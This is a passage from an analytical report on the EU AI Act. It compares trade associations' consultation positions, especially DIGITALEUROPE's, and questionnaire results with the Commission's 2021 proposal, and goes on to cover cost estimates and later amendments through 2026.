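DIGITALEUROPE wanted to limit even self-assessment to serious risks to health and safety. None of the six other respondents limited assessments in this way, although AFME wanted safety to be the basis for deciding what was high-risk. AmCham EU's proposal would require a company selling recruitment software to assess it before launch if the law classed it as high-risk, while DIGITALEUROPE's fallback proposal would not.

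ETNO was more positive about checks before sale. It considered them a "reasonable complement" to liability rules and wanted them to apply to imported systems too, but it warned that involving outside bodies during development would slow products down. ETNO may have been more positive because its members are telecoms operators, which use AI in their own networks and benefit when the systems they buy from others have already been checked. It also wanted hardware manufacturers and software developers to carry more of the responsibility.

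Bitkom recommended self-regulation in addition to mandatory assessments, which it worried could become "massive bottlenecks". AFME expected the testing bodies to struggle for resources, and Keidanren argued that a shortage of skilled people would make it extremely difficult for authorities to do all the work. Limited capacity is a stronger practical argument than DIGITALEUROPE's warning about costs for small companies, because a queue for assessment would delay large firms as well. But a shortage of assessors could also justify introducing the checks gradually, starting with the most dangerous uses.

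Most of the business respondents who discussed the voluntary label had doubts about it. AmCham EU thought it might increase trust but asked who would supervise it. Bitkom expected a variety of labels to cause confusion and thought brands would build trust more effectively. AFME answered "not at all" when asked whether a label would be useful. It feared that market pressure would make the label compulsory in practice, and that customers would not know why a product lacked one. ETNO shared the concern about compulsion but still found a label reasonable. DIGITALEUROPE considered the idea premature, a less negative answer than AFME's but a less favourable one than ETNO's.

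### Respondents who wanted stronger rules

Other respondents wanted independent checks or stricter conditions. The Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM), a Brussels NGO, was particularly concerned about AI in policing and immigration control. Tallberg and colleagues quote its demand that "a trusted external actor" evaluate compliance, rather than leaving this to self-regulation. Undocumented migrants have strong reasons not to complain to the authorities, so a system that relies on complaints after harm has occurred would do little to protect them.

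A European trade union response, also quoted by Tallberg and colleagues, called for a legal requirement that machine-learning software be explainable if it makes decisions about people, especially workers, or forms part of a safety-critical system. Software that did not meet the requirement would be illegal. This would help a worker challenge a dismissal or a rejected application, but it could also ban an accurate system just because nobody can explain its results. Keidanren noted that it is difficult even to describe the capabilities and limits of complex deep-learning systems in terms people can easily understand.

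Stanford HAI, a university institute, also supported more certification. Its *Input on the European Commission White Paper "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) suggested that a high-risk system might have to meet certification requirements before being used for a given purpose, and recommended regular certification of new technologies and their datasets before development and deployment could proceed.

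The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other civil society groups, adopted its opinion in July 2020, after the consultation closed. It recommended revising the definition of high-risk applications, according to Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*. Bodies outside industry were therefore also dissatisfied with the definition, though the EU's data protection watchdog, unlike DIGITALEUROPE, had found it too narrow.

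### What the questionnaire scores show

Tallberg and colleagues used the questionnaire to compare groups of respondents. They started with 1,216 contributions and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. This left 505, of which 201 came from companies and business associations.

The questionnaire asked respondents to rate six concerns about AI from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The concerns included danger to safety, discrimination and decisions that nobody can explain. It used the same scale for six possible mandatory requirements, such as good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The researchers averaged each set of six answers and estimated a mean for each group:

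| Group | Responses in sample | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Not everyone answered every question, so the estimates use 411 responses for concern and 427 for requirements.

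Businesses were clearly less enthusiastic than the other groups, but their average rating of 4.18 was still between "important" and "very important". They differed most from academics over human oversight and the quality of training data, and least over providing information about a system's purpose.

Technology companies and their associations scored 4.06 on requirements and other businesses scored 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the technology industry wanted weaker requirements than other businesses did, although only 52 of the business respondents came from that industry.

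Tallberg and colleagues also concluded that the gap between business and other respondents was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Their regression supports this conclusion for respondents' level of concern about AI. For mandatory requirements, the estimated effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The scores reflect little of the disputes in the position papers. A company could rate human oversight as "very important" and still want to assess its own compliance, limit the rule to very few products, or rely on existing law. Tallberg and colleagues report that DIGITALEUROPE's comments in the consultation included a request to "avoid burdensome requirements for companies serving markets across the world". That request is compatible with either strong or weak support for the requirements themselves.

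Low scores can also mislead, by making a respondent look unconcerned about AI. AFME rated all six requirements 3, or "neutral", and its ratings of the six concerns average only 2.5. It explained in an appendix that it had not rated the concerns highly because existing financial regulation already reduced the risks. For example, firms that use algorithmic trading must have risk controls, notify their regulator and keep detailed records.

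Averages also give each response equal weight, so a single company counts as much as DIGITALEUROPE with all its members. But giving large associations more weight would count some members twice, since Bitkom and others could also respond separately. Because the organisations chose to take part, Tallberg and colleagues were cautious about applying their results to those that did not.

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), led by the Brussels think tank CEPS for the Commission, analysed 6,667 free-text answers to 18 questions and screened 408 position papers. Free-text answers can show conditions that a score does not, such as when a respondent supports human oversight but opposes external assessment. But respondents choose what to write about, and many free-text boxes in the questionnaire allowed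 only 500 characters. AmCham EU commented in its boxes on risk, assessment and labelling but not on the definition of AI, which does not mean it approved of the definition.

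## What the April 2021 proposal adopted and rejected

The Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, ten months after DIGITALEUROPE's response. The draft gave DIGITALEUROPE much of what it wanted on who would check AI systems and on products already covered by their own safety laws, but not on what companies would have to do or whether the checks should cover discrimination.

The table compares DIGITALEUROPE's requests with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). "Met" means only that the draft contains what DIGITALEUROPE asked for, whatever the Commission's reasons.

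| Request in June 2020 | 2021 proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Use the OECD's or the expert group's definition of AI | Article 3(1) adapts the OECD's; Annex I lists techniques | Met |
| Put the use before the sector | Article 6 and Annex III list uses | Met |
| Close the list, and add to it only with evidence, consultation and a transition period | Article 7 allows additions within eight areas | Partly met |
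| Remove "immaterial damages" | Articles 6 and 7 cover health, safety and fundamental rights | Partly met |
| Prefer internal governance to mandatory requirements | Articles 9 to 15 set requirements | Refused |
| Let companies assess themselves | Article 43 allows this for most listed uses | Partly met |
| Limit new assessments to serious health and safety risks | Article 43 covers all high-risk AI | Refused |
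| Use existing procedures for products | Article 43 and Annex II do so | Met |
| Hold back on a voluntary label | Article 69 encourages codes of conduct instead | Met |
| Look for gaps before adding rules on facial recognition | Article 5 bans some police uses | Refused |
| Change liability law very little | Left for a separate law | Undecided |

### Definition and scope

The Commission took the OECD's definition of AI and added "content" to the possible outputs to cover deepfakes. It then restricted the definition to software built with the techniques in Annex I. These were machine learning, methods that use logic or stored knowledge, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) rejects a definition covering only machine learning because it could distort competition between technologies and soon become outdated.

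Under Article 6, an AI system was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, for which the laws in Annex II already required an outside assessment. It was also high-risk if its use appeared in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and the courts. Burri and von Bothmer (2021) judged this concept of high risk "rather broad" in their legal primer, *The New EU Legislation on Artificial Intelligence*.

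The Commission dropped the sector criterion, which went further than DIGITALEUROPE had asked. It reasoned that a sensitive sector such as justice can contain harmless uses, such as managing court documents, and that a sector that looks safe can contain dangerous ones. The change also removed the need for exceptional instances, because recruitment and biometric identification became ordinary entries on the list of high-risk uses.

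Article 7 let the Commission add uses, but only within the eight areas. It could not, for example, add software that sets prices in online shops, however badly that software treated consumers. This largely met DIGITALEUROPE's objection to an open category for consumer rights. In its impact assessment, the Commission also promised evidence, consultation and a transition period before any addition took effect, but it left the transition period out of Article 7. DIGITALEUROPE had wanted the benefits of AI to count when a use was judged, but none of the Commission's ten criteria included them.

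The April 2021 proposal dropped "immaterial damages" from the test for high risk. Economic loss and emotional distress, the examples that had worried DIGITALEUROPE, would not make a system high-risk by themselves, but discrimination and loss of privacy still could because they affect fundamental rights.

### Requirements and checks

Articles 9 to 15 required every high-risk system to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. DIGITALEUROPE had opposed such a single list for all high-risk AI. But providers could choose how to comply, either by following technical standards or by developing their own solutions, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*. Article 15 required a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose, which is close to the "reasonable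 levels" DIGITALEUROPE had suggested. Article 9 made the company's own risk assessment a legal duty, but in addition to the fixed requirements.

The type of assessment would depend on the system. For most uses in Annex III, the provider would carry it out itself. Remote biometric identification would need a notified body unless the provider had applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications. AI in machinery, toys or medical devices would go through the product's usual procedure, which would also cover the AI requirements. The Act would not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Commission would have to take its requirements into account when it next changed the rules for them.

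The Commission considered an alternative close to DIGITALEUROPE's fallback, in which only AI with safety risks would have needed a conformity assessment. Where the risk was to fundamental rights, providers would have had to supply documentation and users would have had heavier duties to manage risk. The Commission rejected this alternative because design decisions affect both kinds of risk, and because fundamental rights law already bound users but left gaps for producers. The second reason is a good reply to the argument that discrimination would remain illegal anyway, since the firm that trained a hiring tool may not be breaking the law when an employer uses it to reject women unfairly.

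DIGITALEUROPE had more success with its complaint about repeated assessments. Under the proposal, a provider whose system kept learning could describe the expected changes in its original documentation and then make them without a new assessment. Only a substantial change outside that plan would require another assessment.

On facial recognition, Article 5 banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. It made exceptions for finding victims such as missing children, preventing imminent threats and locating suspects in serious crimes. DIGITALEUROPE had listed finding missing children as a benefit. The ban did not cover private companies or the later analysis of recordings. The Commission rejected both the complete ban that some civil society groups wanted and reliance on the general requirements alone.

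### A CV-screening tool under three schemes

The software that ranks job applicants and marks women down is a useful test of all three schemes. Suppose a small company trained it on past hiring decisions.

Under the White Paper, the software is high-risk and needs an assessment before sale, by either the company or an outside body.

Under DIGITALEUROPE's scheme, the company must notice the problem and choose a remedy itself. Even the fallback requires no assessment before sale, because the software doesn't endanger anyone's health or safety.

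Under the 2021 proposal, the software is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. The company must:

- examine its training data for possible bias (Article 10);
- set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and monitoring (Article 17);
- check its own compliance, sign a declaration and attach the CE marking;
- register the software in a public EU database;
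- watch how it performs after sale and report serious breaches of fundamental rights.

The employer must follow the instructions and monitor the system. No outside body examines the software first, but an authority can later inspect the documentation and order the company to withdraw the product.

The proposal therefore gives the company a much clearer duty to look for the bias than DIGITALEUROPE's scheme does, but it still relies on the company to find it. In a similar example in its impact assessment, the European Commission accepted that some recruitment software might be profitable only if the provider did not have to prevent it from discriminating against women, and said that non-discrimination should then take priority over the lost business.

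### The options the Commission compared

The impact assessment examined five ways to regulate AI:

- A voluntary label, with rules that would bind any provider who chose to use it.
- Separate laws for particular sectors or uses.
- One law with binding requirements for high-risk AI.
- The same law, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI.
- One law with binding requirements for all AI.

The Commission chose the high-risk law with codes of conduct, but the sector-by-sector option fits DIGITALEUROPE's paper best. DIGITALEUROPE had asked the Commission to build any AI requirements into existing assessments "rather than building a new stand-alone horizontal process for AI", and wanted sector regulators to remain in charge. The fit is imperfect because DIGITALEUROPE accepted a general framework for high-risk AI, and the sector option included new laws on recruitment and facial recognition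 and some bans.

The European Commission objected that separate laws could define AI differently and impose inconsistent duties on the same system. Amending so many laws could also take a long time. These are real drawbacks for a company that sells one product to banks, hospitals and employers, but they matter less to a maker of medical scanners, which deals mainly with one regulator.

Limiting the law to high-risk AI greatly reduced its estimated cost. The Commission assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk, and estimated that compliance would cost a maximum of €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for verification. Covering all AI would have cost about €3 billion, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for verification.

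### What would it cost a small company?

DIGITALEUROPE had warned that smaller companies might be unable to afford expensive and repeated assessments. In the study they led for the Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that certifying an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or about 10 to 14 per cent of the development cost. They estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

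The second figure gives some support to DIGITALEUROPE's complaint. The European Commission put the average annual value added of a small or medium-sized company at €174,000 and assumed that most such companies make only one or two AI applications a year. A start-up with one high-risk product could therefore spend more on its quality management system than on the product. The Commission's headline estimate was only €6,000 to €7,000 per system, but this covered data, documentation and information for users, and left out the quality management system. The Commission assumed that companies whose products already needed an outside assessment would have a quality management system, but a start-up selling CV software may not have one.

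A company can reduce the burden by spreading the cost over later products, and Article 17 allowed smaller providers to have simpler quality management systems. Most small companies would make no high-risk AI. But the Commission conceded that its support measures, such as free advice and lower assessment fees, would not fully offset the costs.

These estimates also pose a problem for DIGITALEUROPE, because the expensive item is a company's internal risk-management procedures, roughly what DIGITALEUROPE had proposed instead of assessments. Its version would have let companies design those procedures more freely, and so perhaps more cheaply, but a small company that took internal governance seriously would still have had to pay for it.

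The figures were soon disputed in public. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Tech Monitor reported that an EU official called this false and said the think tank had confused the impact assessment with a supporting study. That objection is weak, because the Commission took its own cost estimates from the supporting study. The €400,000 is better understood as a worst case, for a company with no quality management system. The think tank's paper also led to headlines about a $36 billion cost to the European economy, and CEPS (2021) published a response because the paper had drawn on a CEPS study.

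Small companies did not all share DIGITALEUROPE's view of regulation. Of those that answered the White Paper consultation, only 16 per cent considered existing law sufficient, while 37 per cent saw gaps in it and 40 per cent saw a need for new legislation. These respondents may not be typical of small companies.

### Did DIGITALEUROPE change the proposal?

Much of the agreement between DIGITALEUROPE's response and the April 2021 proposal is not evidence of influence, because the White Paper had already limited new duties to high-risk AI and planned to use existing product procedures. Influence is more likely on the points where the Commission changed its plan after the consultation.

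The move from sectors to uses is one of these, and DIGITALEUROPE was one of several groups to raise the issue. AmCham EU had also asked for more attention to the specific use, and AFME had pointed out the weakness of the sector criterion.

The proposal also moved towards self-assessment, whereas the White Paper had leaned towards independent checks. The European Commission justified the change by saying that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. Bitkom, AFME and Keidanren had all warned about limited capacity, while DIGITALEUROPE had stressed the cost to small companies. The Commission gave differing accounts of public opinion on this point. According to its memorandum, more than half of those with a view, "especially from the business associations", favoured self-assessment combined with enforcement after sale. According to its impact assessment, 62 per cent supported some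 combination of checks before and after sale, but more respondents supported outside assessment (28 per cent) than self-assessment (21 per cent).

The Commission dropped the label for lower-risk AI, although about half of respondents thought it would be useful and businesses were among the groups more likely to agree. The European Parliament, the Council and ministers from 14 member states had also called for a label. The Commission feared high costs for small companies, confusion with the CE marking, and the difficulty of writing standards for so many kinds of AI. DIGITALEUROPE had raised the last of these problems when it asked how a label could accommodate "the myriad of AI use cases". Its comments may have contributed to the decision, but Bitkom and AFME had also criticised the label.

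In explaining its choices, the European Commission cited an open letter on bans from the digital rights group EDRi and more than 60 other NGOs. It also compared its rule on planned changes to a 2019 idea from the US Food and Drug Administration. But it reported the views of business only by group, and did not attribute any choice between the options to DIGITALEUROPE or any other trade association.

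The Commission credited the High-Level Expert Group, whose guidelines were the source of the mandatory requirements. DIGITALEUROPE's Director-General had helped lead work on the guidelines' assessment list. This is the clearest documented link between DIGITALEUROPE and the proposal, although the association did not want the law to impose those requirements.

The White Paper consultation was one of several opportunities to influence the text. The Commission received more than 130 comments on its inception impact assessment, an early outline of its options, and held further workshops. It also substantially revised the full impact assessment after its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave a negative opinion in December 2020. Neither the memorandum's summary of the consultation nor the Commission's explanation of its options links a change to DIGITALEUROPE, so the case for influence remains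 circumstantial. Direct evidence would be a meeting record, an earlier draft or an official's statement that made such a link.

### DIGITALEUROPE's reaction in August 2021

In its initial findings of 6 August, DIGITALEUROPE (2021) was mostly critical of the proposal, but it welcomed the focus on high-risk uses and the detailed list. It supported a ban on practices "proven to be particularly harmful" and did not discuss facial recognition.

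DIGITALEUROPE called the definition of AI "too wide" because Annex I included basic statistical and search methods. But a year earlier it had endorsed the OECD's definition, which does not limit the techniques covered. Its members may have realised from the list in Annex I how much ordinary software such a definition could cover.

DIGITALEUROPE also argued that the New Legislative Framework would be hard for software companies to use. Many had never dealt with a CE marking or a declaration of conformity, which lawmakers had designed for physical products. It added that risks to fundamental rights are subjective and depend on the use, so a provider would often be unable to assess them. It proposed giving users more of the responsibility and letting the parties divide it by contract. The criticism is fair, since the seller of a CV tool cannot know how every employer will use it. But it applies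 equally to DIGITALEUROPE's 2020 scheme, which relied on companies to assess their own risks.

DIGITALEUROPE objected most strongly to Article 10, which required data to be "free of errors and complete". It said this was almost impossible, and that developers sometimes need to train a system on faulty data so that it can cope with real conditions. It also warned that almost all medical software could become high-risk and face conflicting requirements.

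### The law since then

The final AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, drops the list of techniques and defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. The Act keeps the list of high-risk uses and, for most of them, still lets providers check their own compliance through internal control. But Article 6 now also lets a provider decide that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission had rejected a broader form of self-classification in 2021. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so most CV-ranking tools remain high-risk.

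On liability, a new Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly covers software. The Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses and August 2028 for products. DIGITALEUROPE called the AI omnibus "a necessary pause" in the title of a February 2026 paper. In May 2026 EU negotiators reached a deal that gave DIGITALEUROPE the relief it wanted for machinery but not for medical devices.
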